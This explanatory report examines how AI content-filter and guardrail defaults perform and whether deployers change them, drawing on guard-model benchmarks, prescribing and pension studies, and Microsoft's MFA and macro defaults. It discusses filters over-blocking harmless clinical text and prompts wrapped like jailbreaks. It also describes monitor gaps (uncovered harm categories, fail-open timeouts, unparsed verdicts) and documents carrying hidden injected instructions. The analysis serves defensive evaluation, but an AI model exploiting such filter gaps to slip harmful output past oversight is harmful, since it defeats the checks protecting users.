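| ShieldGemma 2B | 18.3% | 0.0% | Privacy and cyberattacks, 0% |

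Lakera's row is the clearest measurement of a shipped default. A deployer who kept that policy would catch nine in ten harmful prompts but also block one in five harmless ones, which few deployers would tolerate for long. Azure's row is weaker evidence about its default, because the text analysis service returns a severity number and the caller chooses the cut-off. A chatbot behind Azure's built-in medium filter could get a different result.

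A single setting can make a large difference to what Qwen3Guard catches. It labels content as safe, controversial or unsafe, and Waibl and colleagues counted "controversial" as harmful. If they had let controversial content through, the share of harmful content caught would have fallen from 94.9% to 82.3%. The stricter setting did not wrongly block any more prompts, but the test left out borderline cases, probably including questions like the worried dog owner's, and those are the prompts a strict setting would normally block by mistake.

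Three hundred harmless prompts are also too few to establish a low error rate. Qwen3Guard blocked none of them, but the 95% confidence interval for its rate of wrongful blocks runs up to 1.3%. At that upper limit, it would wrongly block about 13,000 requests in the example of a million, more than twice as many as the mild filter blocks.

A filter's results also depend on the test. Waibl and colleagues found that one PolyGuard model, a freely available filter, blocked 0.3% of harmless prompts and caught 94.3% of harmful replies. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guard models on material from reasoning models. In that test, a PolyGuard model blocked 9.1% of safe prompts and had an F1 score below 0.30 on final replies. *TRACE* includes prompts written as attacks, which probably explains part of the gap.

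Configuration may explain another disagreement. In the consultancy Wavestone's *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, NeMo Guardrails marked every prompt as malicious, but Kuamr and colleagues gave it an F1 score of 0.99 on one harmless set. The programmer chooses NeMo's checks and the model behind them, so its scores partly reflect the tester's setup.

### Harm that a lower threshold would not catch

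Most of the misses behind Azure's 52.9% come from gaps in what its filters cover, rather than from a loose threshold. In the four BELLS-O categories that match Microsoft's harm filters, Azure caught about 87% of the prompts. It caught only 7% of prompts about cyberattacks, 13% about invading someone's privacy and 26% about manipulation. A request for help with spying through someone's home camera contains no hate, sex, violence or self-harm, so a stricter threshold would be unlikely to catch it.

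A deployer who moves Azure's filters from medium to low may therefore believe the chatbot is much better protected than it is. The vendor's choice of categories is also a default, and on this test it affected the result more than any threshold setting could have. For requests outside those categories, protection depends on the model's own refusals or on another guardrail.

*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) separates misses that changing the threshold can fix from those it cannot. OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.95 on a standard measure of ranking, which means that a harmful image outscored a harmless one in about 95% of random pairings. At a threshold of 0.5, the service flagged images sparingly, and 98.2% of its flags for sexual content were correct. A lower threshold would catch more harmful images but also flag more harmless ones. For images that express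 stereotypes, detection was close to random at every threshold.

Filters also struggle with hateful text that contains no hateful words. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services with five million queries. All five missed implicit hate speech, which relies on coded messages, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people. They also blocked too much counter-speech, in which people respond to hate, and too many slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. The services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the coded hate but would also block more counter-speech.

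In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models used as moderators, one model did not flag a slur-free statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. It also raised few false alarms, so a deployer who judged it by customer complaints would have thought it excellent. Specialised guard models raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models in the benchmark, but could miss more harm outside the areas their documentation covers.

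### Where the average misleads

A filter can have a low error rate averaged over many topics and still hardly work for a particular deployer. In *Azure OpenAI*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Müller (2025) describes a tool that transcribes and documents sessions for psychiatrists and psychologists. Azure's self-harm filter kept blocking routine clinical phrases such as "no self-injury intentions". Clinicians have to record these phrases, so the tool was unusable for this work.

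This is one developer's account, and it does not describe the default settings, because Müller had already customised the filters and turned the other categories down as far as Microsoft allowed. Müller had also asked for an exemption on self-harm. A Microsoft moderator replied that the system cannot inherently distinguish a clinical assessment from a real expression of intent.

Microsoft's published definitions do not settle how the filter should treat a note that a patient reports past suicidal thoughts. They put medical uses of self-harm terms under "safe", personal experiences, including seeking professional help, under "low", and personal experiences of self-harm or suicide under "medium". The note could fit any of the three, and of these the default blocks only "medium". A psychiatric clinic meets this problem every day, while a garden shop could run the same filter for years without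 noticing it. The clinic has a good reason to override the filter but needs Microsoft's approval to switch it off.

Filters also make more mistakes with harmless requests that resemble attacks. When Waibl and colleagues put harmless requests into the wrapping that jailbreaks use, Lakera's default policy flagged 81.9% of them. They counted these flags as errors because the requests were harmless. A vendor could reasonably reply that customers who format an ordinary question like an attack should expect that it may be flagged. The error rate therefore depends heavily on whether the filter is meant to block only harmful requests or anything that looks like an attack.

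The same default may also give less protection in some languages than in others. Microsoft trained and tested its text filters for the four harm categories on English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It says the filters can work in many other languages, but that quality may vary and deployers should do their own testing. If the garden chain opens shops in Poland and keeps the filter at "medium", the error rates in Polish may be quite different, and a passive deployer is the least likely to run the test that would reveal this.

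### What tuning adds

A deployer can learn what a threshold does before it affects customers. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a "detect" mode that reports what a guardrail would have caught without blocking anything. The deployer can start at high strength, look at the harmless messages it flags, try medium, and turn on blocking once the results look right. This requires some real traffic and someone to read it.

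Abdulkadir tried to automate the choice of safety settings. The project tested all 48 combinations of four optional safety prompts and three filter modes, each on 50 malware requests, 50 jailbreaks and 50 harmless prompts. An automated search found settings about as good as the best of the 48 in roughly an eighth of the time.

The improvements are hard to trust. Without safety prompts or a filter, the model gave harmful replies to 48% of the malware requests. The rate fell to 38% with a filter cut-off of 0.8, and to 44% with a cut-off of 0.5. A cut-off of 0.5 blocks everything that 0.8 blocks and more, so its rate should be no higher on the same replies. The gap is three prompts out of 50, and the model's replies vary from run to run.

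The same classifier also served as filter and judge. The filter replaced flagged replies with a stock refusal, and the judge then scored each request and reply together. Many of the replies judged harmful because of the request may therefore have been refusals. If so, the filter worked better than the 90% jailbreak success rate in Abdulkadir's results suggests.

*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau et al., 2026) used more data and a stronger method. Its guardrail is a general-purpose language model instructed to answer BLOCK or ALLOW. The model produces no score, so a deployer adjusts it by rewriting the instructions rather than moving a threshold. The deployer first chooses the highest acceptable share of missed attacks, for example 20%. Software then writes many versions of the instructions and tests them on labelled attacks that were not used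 to write them. It discards every version that might exceed the limit and keeps the remaining version that lets the most harmless content through.

A version that misses 19% of the test attacks does not qualify for a 20% limit, because its true miss rate may be above 20%. The method calculates an upper confidence bound, roughly the highest true miss rate that is plausible given the test results, and requires that bound to be below the limit. In the simpler of the two procedures, which compares 20 versions, a version can miss about 16% of 903 attacks and still qualify. With only 149 attacks, it can miss about 11%. A deployer with little test data therefore has to use a stricter guardrail than the limit itself requires, and block more customers.

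The main test used documents, some of which contained hidden instructions for an AI system. With a short, unoptimised prompt, GPT-4o mini missed 60% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 10% of the harmless documents. After tuning for a 20% limit on missed attacks, it missed 11% and wrongly blocked 14%. Tuning for a 10% limit cut the misses to 2%, but it then wrongly blocked 42% of the harmless documents.

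Tuning made a large difference there, but a deployer could have had much the same result by choosing PIGuard, a ready-made classifier. When Jawad and colleagues ran it on the same documents, it missed 15% of the attacks and let through 86% of the harmless documents. Google's Model Armor let through 98% of the harmless documents but missed 94% of the attacks, though it grades its detections, so another cut-off might have caught more. On this task, the choice of product mattered about as much as the tuning. Even a passive deployer makes that choice, often by accepting whatever the cloud platform offers.

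The tuning also needed about 2,400 labelled documents. The guarantee holds only while new traffic resembles those documents, and it does not cover attackers who adapt. A vendor could do this work once and ship the better instructions as its default, but it could not promise the same error rates to customers with different traffic, such as a clinic and a garden shop.

A vendor also can't assume that more detailed instructions are better. Waibl and colleagues tested a very short set of instructions and two longer ones on four general-purpose models. GPT-5.2 judged 93.9% of prompts correctly with the short version and 89.8% with a longer one that listed all the harm categories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 74.5% to 84.5% with the same change. A guardrail can therefore get worse when a deployer changes the model but keeps the instructions.

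### When the filter gives no answer

Filters sometimes return no result, and these error rates don't cover those cases. Azure's filter then fails open, as the first section described, and a deployer can easily miss the failure. According to Microsoft, a blocked request returns either an error with the code "content_filter" or a reply marked as stopped for that reason. Code that checks only for these signs will treat an unscreened reply as a clean one.

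A general-purpose model acting as the filter can often fail to give a usable verdict. In the BELLS-O test of input filters, the open model gpt-oss-20b gave one on an average of 1,124 of the 1,400 prompts. The remaining prompts, about a fifth of the total, would go through unscreened if a deployer's code failed open, or be blocked, harmless or not, if it failed closed. Jawad and colleagues chose to fail open, so their software allowed the content if it could not interpret the judge's reply.

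Slow filters have the same problem if the deployer sets a time limit. Most of the specialised filters in BELLS-O took about 0.2 seconds per prompt, while Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 1.4 seconds and gpt-oss-20b 1.8. A deployer who set a one-second limit and let prompts through when the filter timed out could pay for either of these models and still leave much of the traffic unscreened.

Many chatbots stream their replies, displaying the text while the model is still writing it, which adds a difficulty even when the filter works. Checking the complete reply makes the customer wait, while checking it in pieces means classifying unfinished sentences. When the Gemini API blocks a request, it returns an error without the blocked content, and in a streamed reply the error arrives as an event in the stream. The deployer's code must detect that event and handle any text already on the screen. If the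 code simply stops, the person who asked about slug pellets may be left with half an answer.

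## Do people who run software change its defaults?

The worked example in the first section assumed that passive deployers handle 70% of traffic and that a tenth of them would switch off a filter the vendor had turned on. Both figures were invented, but researchers have measured their combination, q × (1 − r), for other kinds of decision. This is the share of people who end up with an option when it is the default, minus the share who end up with it when they have to ask for it. The difference is 63 percentage points in the worked example.

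The best-known estimate is much lower. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) pooled 58 results, with 73,675 participants, that compared people who had to opt in to something with people who had to opt out, in areas such as shopping, health care and environmental choices. Uptake was 0.68 standard deviations higher when people had to opt out (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 results that recorded a yes-or-no choice, the average difference was 27 percentage points. If guardrail defaults had the same effect, turning the filter on by default in the worked example would prevent about 9.5 harmful outputs per million instead of 22.

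An effect of 0.68 does not always mean 27 points. For yes-or-no choices, Jachimowicz and colleagues calculated the effect, *d*, with an arcsine transformation, whose standard form is

d = 2 × arcsin(√p_out) − 2 × arcsin(√p_in)

Here p_out is the share who end up with the option when they must opt out, and p_in is the share when they must opt in. A *d* of 0.68 can mean a rise from 33% to 67%, from 5% to 29%, or from 80% to 98%. If most deployers would switch a filter on anyway, a default can affect fewer of them.

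For the same reason, a high retention rate does not show that a default had much influence. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) describes an experiment in which researchers asked people whether they would be organ donors if they moved to a new state. When donating was the default, 82% chose it, compared with 79% when there was no default and people had to choose, and 42% when the default was not to donate. Nearly everyone who kept the "donate" default would have picked it anyway, while the "don't donate" default changed many people's answers.

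### Why people keep what they are given

Psychologists usually give three reasons why people keep defaults. People may read a default as advice from whoever set it. Changing it takes effort. People may also treat the default as something they already have, so giving it up feels like a loss.

Users may take a default as the vendor's advice when the vendor gave none. Spool (2011), in *Do users change their settings?*, describes an informal survey of several hundred users of an early version of Microsoft Word, which shipped with automatic saving turned off. Nearly all of them had left it off, and those Spool's team interviewed assumed that Microsoft had a reason. Spool's contacts at Microsoft found that a programmer had filled the settings file with zeroes, which meant "off", as a placeholder. The programmer expected somebody to supply the real defaults later, but nobody did.

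A deployer who takes Google's default of "Off" as a recommendation is right, because Google also recommends that setting. It is riskier to assume that a default is a recommendation when nobody explains it, as with whether a LiteLLM integration fails open.

The effort needed to change a default can range from a click to a formal application. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement. Microsoft similarly requires customers to get approval before turning off its harm filters.

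Jachimowicz and colleagues tested the three explanations by having two trained coders rate how strongly each study's design was likely to trigger each one. Defaults that looked like advice or like the status quo had larger effects, but effort made no detectable difference. This is weak evidence against the effort explanation, because the studies rarely varied how hard it was to opt out. The coders also judged from descriptions of the experiments, and agreed only moderately about advice and effort.

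### How far to trust the average

The 58 results vary widely. The default had a significant effect in the expected direction in 46, no significant effect in ten, and significantly reduced uptake in two. Jachimowicz and colleagues estimated that about 98% of the variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. They tried to explain these differences by the subject of the choice, the type of experiment, the country, the three psychological causes and several other factors, but over 90% of the remaining variation still reflected real differences rather than chance. The average is therefore a poor predictor of the effect of any single default, including a content filter's.

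The effect of defaults may vary partly because people care more about some choices than others. Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices than on environmental ones. *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, in Behavioral Scientist, suggests that people hold stronger and more divided views about the environment than about things like search engines. Google has paid Apple and Mozilla billions of dollars in a year to be the default search engine in their browsers, so it presumably expects many users not to switch.

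When people have firm views, a default can backfire. White and colleagues cite a study of parents deciding whether to vaccinate their sons against human papillomavirus. When parents had to opt in, 75% accepted the vaccine, compared with 52% when vaccination was the default and they could opt out.

White and colleagues think a default's influence also depends on how long people spend on the decision. In their experiments, people decided whether to donate to a charity or service organisation, in some cases with only two seconds to choose. The default had a clear advantage when decisions were quick and little or none when people took longer. The vendor's default may therefore have little influence on a company that holds a meeting about its content filter. But people don't always use the time they have. New employees have plenty of time to think about a pension, yet in one well-known study 86%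 joined when enrolment was automatic and only about 50% when they had to sign up. Deployers may likewise have time to review the safety settings but never open them, which leaves the vendor's defaults in place.

A more serious objection is that published studies may overestimate the effect of defaults. Journals tend to prefer striking results, so experiments in which a default did nothing may never be published. Defaults are one type of *nudge*, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves all the options open. A 2022 meta-analysis in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* pooled 447 effects of nudges and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* and reduced the average to 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults,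 the estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12. Its plausible range was zero to 0.43, so it was unclear whether these nudges work on average.

Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, used other corrections and got average effects between −0.01 and 0.08. They still said it is reasonable to expect large, consistent effects from defaults, as an exception. They cite only Jachimowicz and colleagues' meta-analysis for this, so their claim is not independent support. A later meta-analysis, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, gives defaults an effect of 0.58, but from only 14 results and with an interval of 0.17 to 1.00.

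Jachimowicz and colleagues had looked for publication bias themselves and found signs of the opposite. They estimated that eight studies with unusually large effects were missing, and adding them raised the average to 0.80. They suggest that researchers may not bother to publish another replication of an effect everyone believes in. That is possible, but their method assumes that results scatter symmetrically around the average, and when the true effects vary this much, the scatter may be lopsided for reasons other than missing studies.

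The corrections that bring the average close to zero have problems too. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that these corrections assume true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. With an average near zero, that would mean almost half of all nudges work in the wrong direction, although 91% of the published estimates are positive. Researchers may have left many negative results unpublished, or most nudges may have a small positive effect and a few a large one. The data fit both explanations. Using a different method, Replication Index estimates that about 72% of the significant positive results would be significant again if the studies were repeated exactly. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, calls averages over such different interventions meaningless, whether corrected or not.

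DellaVigna and Linos compared nudge studies published in academic journals with the complete record of 126 trials by two organisations that test nudges for governments. According to *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, the published nudges raised uptake by 8.7 percentage points on average, and those in the 126 trials by 1.4. If the 27-point average effect of defaults shrank by the same factor, it would be about four points. The trials covered nudges in general, so four is a pessimistic guess for defaults, but the gap is a reason to look at studies of professionals at work before relying on the 27-point figure.

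### Administrators and their settings

The people who configure guardrails are mostly programmers and administrators, who might review the settings more carefully than someone buying light bulbs. In *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2015) examined how customers configured a commercial data-storage system and checked their findings against two widely used free programs, the Apache web server and the MySQL database.

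| Software | Installations | Settings studied | Changed by more than half of users | Changed by fewer than 1% of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial storage system | Many thousands | 412 | 6.1% | 54.1% |
| MySQL | 260 | 221 | 10.0% | 49.8% |
| Apache | 168 | 90 | 16.7% | 31.1% |

The storage figures are the most reliable because they cover every customer on one version. The Apache and MySQL files came from people who had posted their complete configuration online, often because something had gone wrong.

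Most of these unchanged settings are weak evidence of neglect. Nobody in the MySQL sample had changed the block size of the key cache, and probably nobody needed to. Many of the settings that over 90% of users did change describe the customer's own system, so the vendor could hardly have supplied sensible values. A content filter falls between these two cases. The vendor can choose a workable default, but the right value depends on whether the deployer is a garden shop or a psychiatric clinic.

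Xu and colleagues also studied configuration errors that users had reported, and found that unchanged defaults caused many of them. In the storage system, 94 of 207 errors (45%) came from keeping a default that the customer should have changed. The share was 17.5% for Apache, 30% for the data-processing system Hadoop and 53% for MySQL. These are shares of reported errors, not of all unchanged defaults. Most of the settings involved were ones that more than 5% of users had changed, so other administrators had recognised that they mattered.

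In one case, Hadoop users had left their data folders at the default location, a directory for temporary files. Everything worked until the machines restarted and the data was lost. A guardrail that fails open could also go unnoticed, because it behaves normally until the filter stops responding.

Administrators changed settings with a visible effect more often than settings that control the software's internals. Deployers notice when a filter's threshold is too strict because customers complain that the chatbot will not answer them. They may not notice that it is too loose until a harmful reply becomes public, and a user who wanted that reply is unlikely to report it.

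When administrators changed a setting, they used few of the available values. For nearly half of the storage system's numeric settings, the customers who changed them chose five or fewer distinct values in total. Apache offers 16 levels of detail for its error log, but only six appeared in the sample. This evidence suggests that few deployers would use the fine gradations of the threshold in OpenAI's moderation service.

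Xu and colleagues think some of this uniformity comes from templates that administrators share, much as programmers paste in vendors' sample guardrail settings.

Spool's survey seems to contradict this. Fewer than 5% of the Word users had changed any of more than 150 settings, but programmers and designers almost always had. They had often changed over 40% of the settings, and some had changed as many as 80%. The finding about programmers and designers rests on very few people, though. If 500 users had replied, fewer than 25 would have changed a setting, and nearly all the programmers and designers must have been among them. Respondents also had to be willing to find a settings file on their hard disk and email it to a stranger, so they may not be typical users.

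Even if the finding is right, it concerns programmers' own tools, and customising those is poor evidence that a person will review a guardrail. A programmer who dislikes a setting in a word processor sees it every day and can change it without asking anyone. The same programmer may never see what the content filter in their employer's chatbot does, and may hesitate to change it because the legal department or the security team might object.

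### Doctors and prescribing software

Hospitals offer a cleaner test of whether experts change defaults, because prescribing software records every choice and a hospital can change a default on a known date. In November 2022, a large health system in Pennsylvania set the default length of prescriptions for statins, which lower cholesterol, to 90 days. In *Change in Default Prescription Length and Statin Prescribing Behavior*, Mehta, Fanaroff and colleagues (2025) found that the share of 90-day prescriptions rose from 70.7% to 91.7%. Using prescriptions for a thyroid drug whose default had not changed as a comparison, they estimated that the new default raised the share by 20.3 percentage points. A survey taken only after the change would have shown that about 92% of prescriptions followed the default, but not that doctors had already been choosing 90 days for most patients.

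The default had a smaller effect when doctors had more reason to think about the number of tablets. *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* (Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial at 36 clinics and emergency departments in New York, with 490 prescribers and 21,331 patients. At half the sites, the software began to fill in ten tablets for every new prescription of the common opioid painkillers, instead of usually filling in 30 or leaving the field blank.

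| | Ten tablets or fewer, before | Ten tablets or fewer, after |
|---|---|---|
| Sites with the new default | 38.3% | 54.1% |
| Other sites | 28.4% | 36.0% |

After adjusting for differences between the sites, Bachhuber and colleagues found that the default raised the share of small prescriptions by 7.6 percentage points. Prescribers still gave more than ten tablets in 46% of cases at the sites with the new default. The effect was two percentage points larger after the first six months.

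Small prescriptions were also becoming more common at the sites without the new default. Looking only at the sites with the new default would have shown a rise of almost 16 points, about twice the default's real effect. Vendors or researchers could similarly overestimate the effect of a new guardrail default if they compare settings before and after the change but have no comparison group.

*Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* (Lord, Walker and colleagues, 2026) had no such comparison group. It uses data from 2017 and 2018, when an emergency department in Memphis removed a default of 20 tablets so that prescribers had to enter a number themselves. The average prescription fell from 18.2 to 15.4 tablets, though growing concern about opioids may have caused part of the fall. Senior surgeons cut their prescriptions by about five tablets, but surgical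 trainees hardly changed theirs. Since both groups treated similar patients, Lord and colleagues suspect that the old default had become the trainees' habit. If so, a vendor that removes a bad default will not immediately undo its influence, especially if the old value survives in tutorials and copied code.

The effect of a default can also vary by drug. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a review of research on doctors, describes a trial of software that listed only generic versions when a doctor searched for a brand name. Generic prescribing rose by 10.5 percentage points for beta blockers, which treat heart conditions, and by 4 points for statins. For a group of stomach medicines, the estimated rise was 2.1 points and could have been due to chance.

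These hospital effects range from about 2 to 20 points, all below the 27-point average for defaults in general. In the worked example, an effect of 7.6 points would prevent fewer than three harmful outputs per million, and one of 20.3 points would prevent about seven. But guardrail defaults could have a larger effect than prescribing defaults, even though doctors and deployers are both experts. A doctor sees the default on every prescription and can override it each time, while a deployer may see a filter setting only once, when building the chatbot, or never.

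### Which guardrail settings deployers will probably leave alone

Deployers are most likely to keep a default when they do not see the setting at work. The most direct support for this is Xu and colleagues' comparison of visible and internal settings. Deployers may well keep Azure's fail-open default, since they can easily miss the failure.

People should also be more likely to keep a default when doing so has no immediate drawback. *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate* describes a company that enrolled new employees in a pension plan at 12% of their pay, although it added money only to contributions above 12%. The deduction reduced every pay packet, and after a year only a quarter of the employees had kept the default. Their incomes were about a third lower than the usual relationship between pay and contributions would predict. Small deployers with no staff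 to spare for safety settings may likewise be the ones who keep a default that does not suit them, though a study of pensions cannot establish that.

A filter as strict as Lakera's default policy would soon draw complaints from customers, while one that ships switched off would cause no such complaints at first. Deployers are therefore likely to keep loose defaults more often than strict ones, even if the two are equally easy to change.

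Unclear ownership probably also makes people more likely to keep defaults, though the evidence is mostly indirect. Programmers change the settings of their editors, which clearly belong to them. In a company, the administrator may assume that the programmers chose the filter settings, while the programmers assume that the administrator or the vendor did. The hospitals in Pennsylvania and New York changed the default number of tablets or days once for everybody, rather than waiting for each doctor to reconsider it. AWS's organisation-wide guardrails let an administrator do the same for a company's chatbots, provided that somebody in the company knows it is their job.

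## What happened when vendors changed security defaults?

Microsoft has twice changed a security default for millions of customers and published figures on what followed. In 2019 it began turning on an extra sign-in check for new business customers. In 2022 it made *macros*, small programs inside Office documents, harder to run in documents from the internet. Both changes are *natural experiments*, which let people compare what happened before and after a change on a known date, or with and without it. Neither is as reliable as the hospital trials, because Microsoft did not assign customers at random. Attackers can also respond to a new default in a way that patients and doctors do not.

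### A protection that almost nobody chose

*Multifactor authentication* (MFA) requires users to prove their identity with something besides a password, usually a code or an approval on their phone. According to Microsoft, only 0.7% of monthly active users of its business sign-in service used MFA in 2017. The company made it free for every customer in 2018, but the share rose to just 1.8% over the next year, so price had not been the main obstacle. Administrators feared that users would object, and they had small budgets and a backlog of other work.

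In October 2019 Microsoft introduced "security defaults" for new *tenants*, its word for an organisation's account with its own users and settings. Weinert (2020), writing for Microsoft's identity security team in *Introducing security defaults*, explains that the setting requires all users to register for MFA and asks for the second proof of identity mostly when they sign in on a new device or app. It also blocks old programs that cannot handle MFA.

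Microsoft reported in November 2023 that more than 80% of new tenants leave the setting on. Before the change, under 2% of users had MFA. The difference is almost 80 percentage points, compared with an average of 27 for defaults in general, although the 80% is a share of organisations and the 2% is a share of people. The setting is also a strict default that users notice, the kind the previous section suggested deployers would be more likely to reject. MFA may be easier to tolerate than a content filter, because legitimate users can get in by entering the code.

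MFA use rose to just over 37% of users by November 2023, but the default did not cause all of that rise. Microsoft also credits changes in work during the pandemic. It attributes more than half of MFA use to security defaults, so up to 18% of all users had MFA by some other route, about ten times the share who had MFA at all in 2019. Some of the organisations in this 18% may have started on the default and changed settings later, but many probably adopted MFA without it.

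The starting point is also uncertain. Weinert's "most optimistic" measurement, from January 2020, was that about 9% of organisational users ever used MFA to sign in. From that baseline, use roughly quadrupled rather than growing twentyfold. It has grown more slowly since, reaching 41% in Microsoft's 2024 report, according to ITPro's *Microsoft logs 600 million identity attacks per day*.

### Did the default prevent 80% of break-ins?

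Weinert (2022) reports in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* that by May 2022 security defaults covered more than 30 million organisations, which suffered 80% less compromise than Microsoft's tenants overall. The default may not explain the whole difference, because these organisations already differed from the rest before it was switched on. Almost all were new, since Microsoft had not yet extended the default to tenants created before October 2019. They were probably also smaller and simpler, because security defaults suit organisations without the staff or licences for Conditional Access, Microsoft's more flexible set of sign-in rules.

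Organisation size alone could produce a gap like this. If every account had a 1% chance of a break-in each year and nobody used MFA, about one in ten organisations with ten accounts would have a break-in that year, compared with nearly every organisation with 1,000 accounts. The small organisations would appear about 90% safer with no extra protection. Microsoft did not specify whether it counted compromises per organisation or per account.

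Other differences would instead make the default look less effective than it was. Weinert notes that organisations without security experts are often the most vulnerable, so the new tenants might have done worse than average without the default. The comparison group also included large companies that enforced MFA through Conditional Access. Without knowing the size of each bias, one cannot tell whether 80% is too high or too low.

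The evidence is better on what MFA does for a single account. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) examined Microsoft business accounts with suspicious activity between April and September 2022. Specialists reviewed a sample by hand, and the researchers, who all worked for Microsoft, scaled the results up to the whole population. They estimated that attackers broke into 1.0071% of accounts without MFA and 0.0079% of accounts with it, a reduction of 99.22%. This comparison also has a selection problem, because people who use MFA may be more careful in other ways.

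A second test in the same paper largely avoids that problem. Meyer and colleagues found 7,861 accounts with MFA where attackers had a leaked password and tried to use it. MFA stopped 98.6% of these attempts. Because the attackers already had the passwords, the extra login check must have provided most of the protection, however careful the owners were.

Tenants with MFA by default had 80% less compromise, a smaller reduction than one would expect if MFA stops about 99% of attacks on an account. One likely reason is that users could skip registration for 14 days, and an attacker with the password could get in during that time. A retention rate therefore counts some organisations as protected while part of their staff is not. Microsoft removed the option to skip registration for new tenants in December 2024, as announced in *Update to security defaults* (Gupta, 2024), and began removing it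 for existing ones the following month.

### Old tenants that had never changed a setting

In June 2022 Microsoft began extending the default to older tenants that had not changed any security setting since setup, which makes them passive deployers in the strict sense. Weinert expected the extension to protect another 60 million accounts. Administrators received an email and then a prompt at sign-in. They could accept the change, postpone it for up to 14 days or opt out.

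More than 94% of the tenants that received the default kept it. Under 6% seem to have switched it off, compared with the 10% of passive deployers assumed in the first section's worked example.

That figure probably makes the default look somewhat more successful than it was. Microsoft started with tenants that were not using old programs the change would have broken, so it avoided many of the customers with the best reason to refuse. The count may also leave out administrators who opted out at the prompt, since Microsoft reported only on tenants to which it had "rolled out" the setting. Some of the rest may have opted out later. In January 2020, only a few hundred of the first 60,000 or so new tenants had opted out, at most about 1%, but by 2023 the share could have been as high as 20%.

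Opting out does not always reduce protection. Most of those who opted out early did so to use Conditional Access, which lets an administrator set stricter rules as well as exceptions. A company that replaces a content filter's default policy with a custom one would likewise lower the retention rate, whether the change made its chatbot safer or less safe.

In October 2024, Microsoft went beyond a default and made MFA mandatory for several of its administration websites, according to the company. Other protections still depend on the customer. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) presents Baseline Security Mode, a bundle of Microsoft 365 settings, as an example of "secure by default", but advises customers to enable it.

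### Office macros and the missing button

Macros can automate useful work, such as filling in a monthly sales report, but they can also download malicious software. Before 2022, Office ran a macro from the internet only after the user clicked a button in a yellow bar, but one click was enough. Attackers asked people to click the button, often with an official-looking picture in the document, and Check Point Research's *The Death of “Please Enable Macros” and What it Means* (2022) reports that users did so "by the tens of thousands".

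Administrators could already block internet macros completely, leaving users no choice, but the setting was off by default, as Sophos' *At last Office macros from the internet to be blocked by default* points out. Companies that had already turned it on noticed nothing when the default changed.

In February 2022 Microsoft announced that it would remove the button that let users run macros in Office files from the internet. Windows attaches a hidden label, the "Mark of the Web", to files that people download or receive by email. Under the new default, Office blocks macros in files with this label. A user who still wants to run a macro has to save the file, open its properties and tick "Unblock".

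Macros from the internet were therefore off by default both before and after the change, so a survey that recorded only whether they were on or off would have found no difference. Microsoft changed how much effort an override took for the person the attacker was trying to persuade. Jachimowicz and colleagues detected no influence of effort, but none of the explanations they tested involved somebody pressing people to opt out.

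Guardrails also differ in how easily customers can turn them off. Azure's text filters for OpenAI models and for serverless catalogue models have the same default threshold, but customers need Microsoft's approval to turn off the OpenAI filter, while they can turn off the other with a toggle. The OpenAI filter will therefore probably stay on more often when customers complain about it.

### Attackers moved before the rollout

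The email security company Proofpoint counts the attack campaigns that its researchers analyse by hand. According to its report *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*, the use of macro-enabled attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Over the same months, campaigns with Windows shortcut files, which can start a malicious program when opened, rose by 1,675%.

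The second percentage makes the change look bigger than it was because the starting count was very small. Computer Weekly's *Cyber criminals pivot away from macros as Microsoft changes bite* gives the underlying counts: shortcut campaigns rose from fewer than ten to just over 70, while macro campaigns fell from just under 70 to just over 21.

The timing makes it hard to credit the new default itself with the fall. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* gives these dates for most of the Office programs concerned:

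| Office users | New default available from |
|---|---|
| Preview version | 12 April 2022 |
| Main version | 27 July 2022 |
| Slowest business version | 10 January 2023 |

Proofpoint's count ended in June, when many users, probably most, still had the old button. Microsoft paused the change in early July, citing "user feedback" without giving details, and resumed it later that month with clearer instructions for files on shared drives. The pause did not noticeably affect the trend. According to Proofpoint, attackers had already moved on because they began looking for ways around the block when Microsoft announced it.

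Part of the fall may have other causes. Proofpoint's figure includes an older type of Excel macro, which Microsoft had already disabled by default in January 2022, according to Malwarebytes' *Microsoft takes macros out of the equation for five Office apps* (2022). The large criminal group that spreads the Emotet malware also caused a spike in those macros in March, then became less active in April. With a few dozen campaigns a month, one group can change the total considerably.

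The attackers' choice of replacements is stronger evidence that Microsoft's decision mattered. Many switched to container files, which bundle other files together. Windows labels a downloaded container, but the document inside could escape the label, so Office would still offer the old button. More than half of the 15 groups that Proofpoint saw using one such format, ISO, had started after January 2022. Attackers would have had less reason to pick formats that defeat this check if they had abandoned macros for unrelated reasons. The *TTP Advisory* that Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre published in June 2022 also linked the new methods to Microsoft's change.

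Macros also stayed rare after the rollout. IBM counted emails instead of campaigns and found that 93% fewer emails had documents containing the main type of macro in 2023 than in 2022.

### How much did attacks fall overall?

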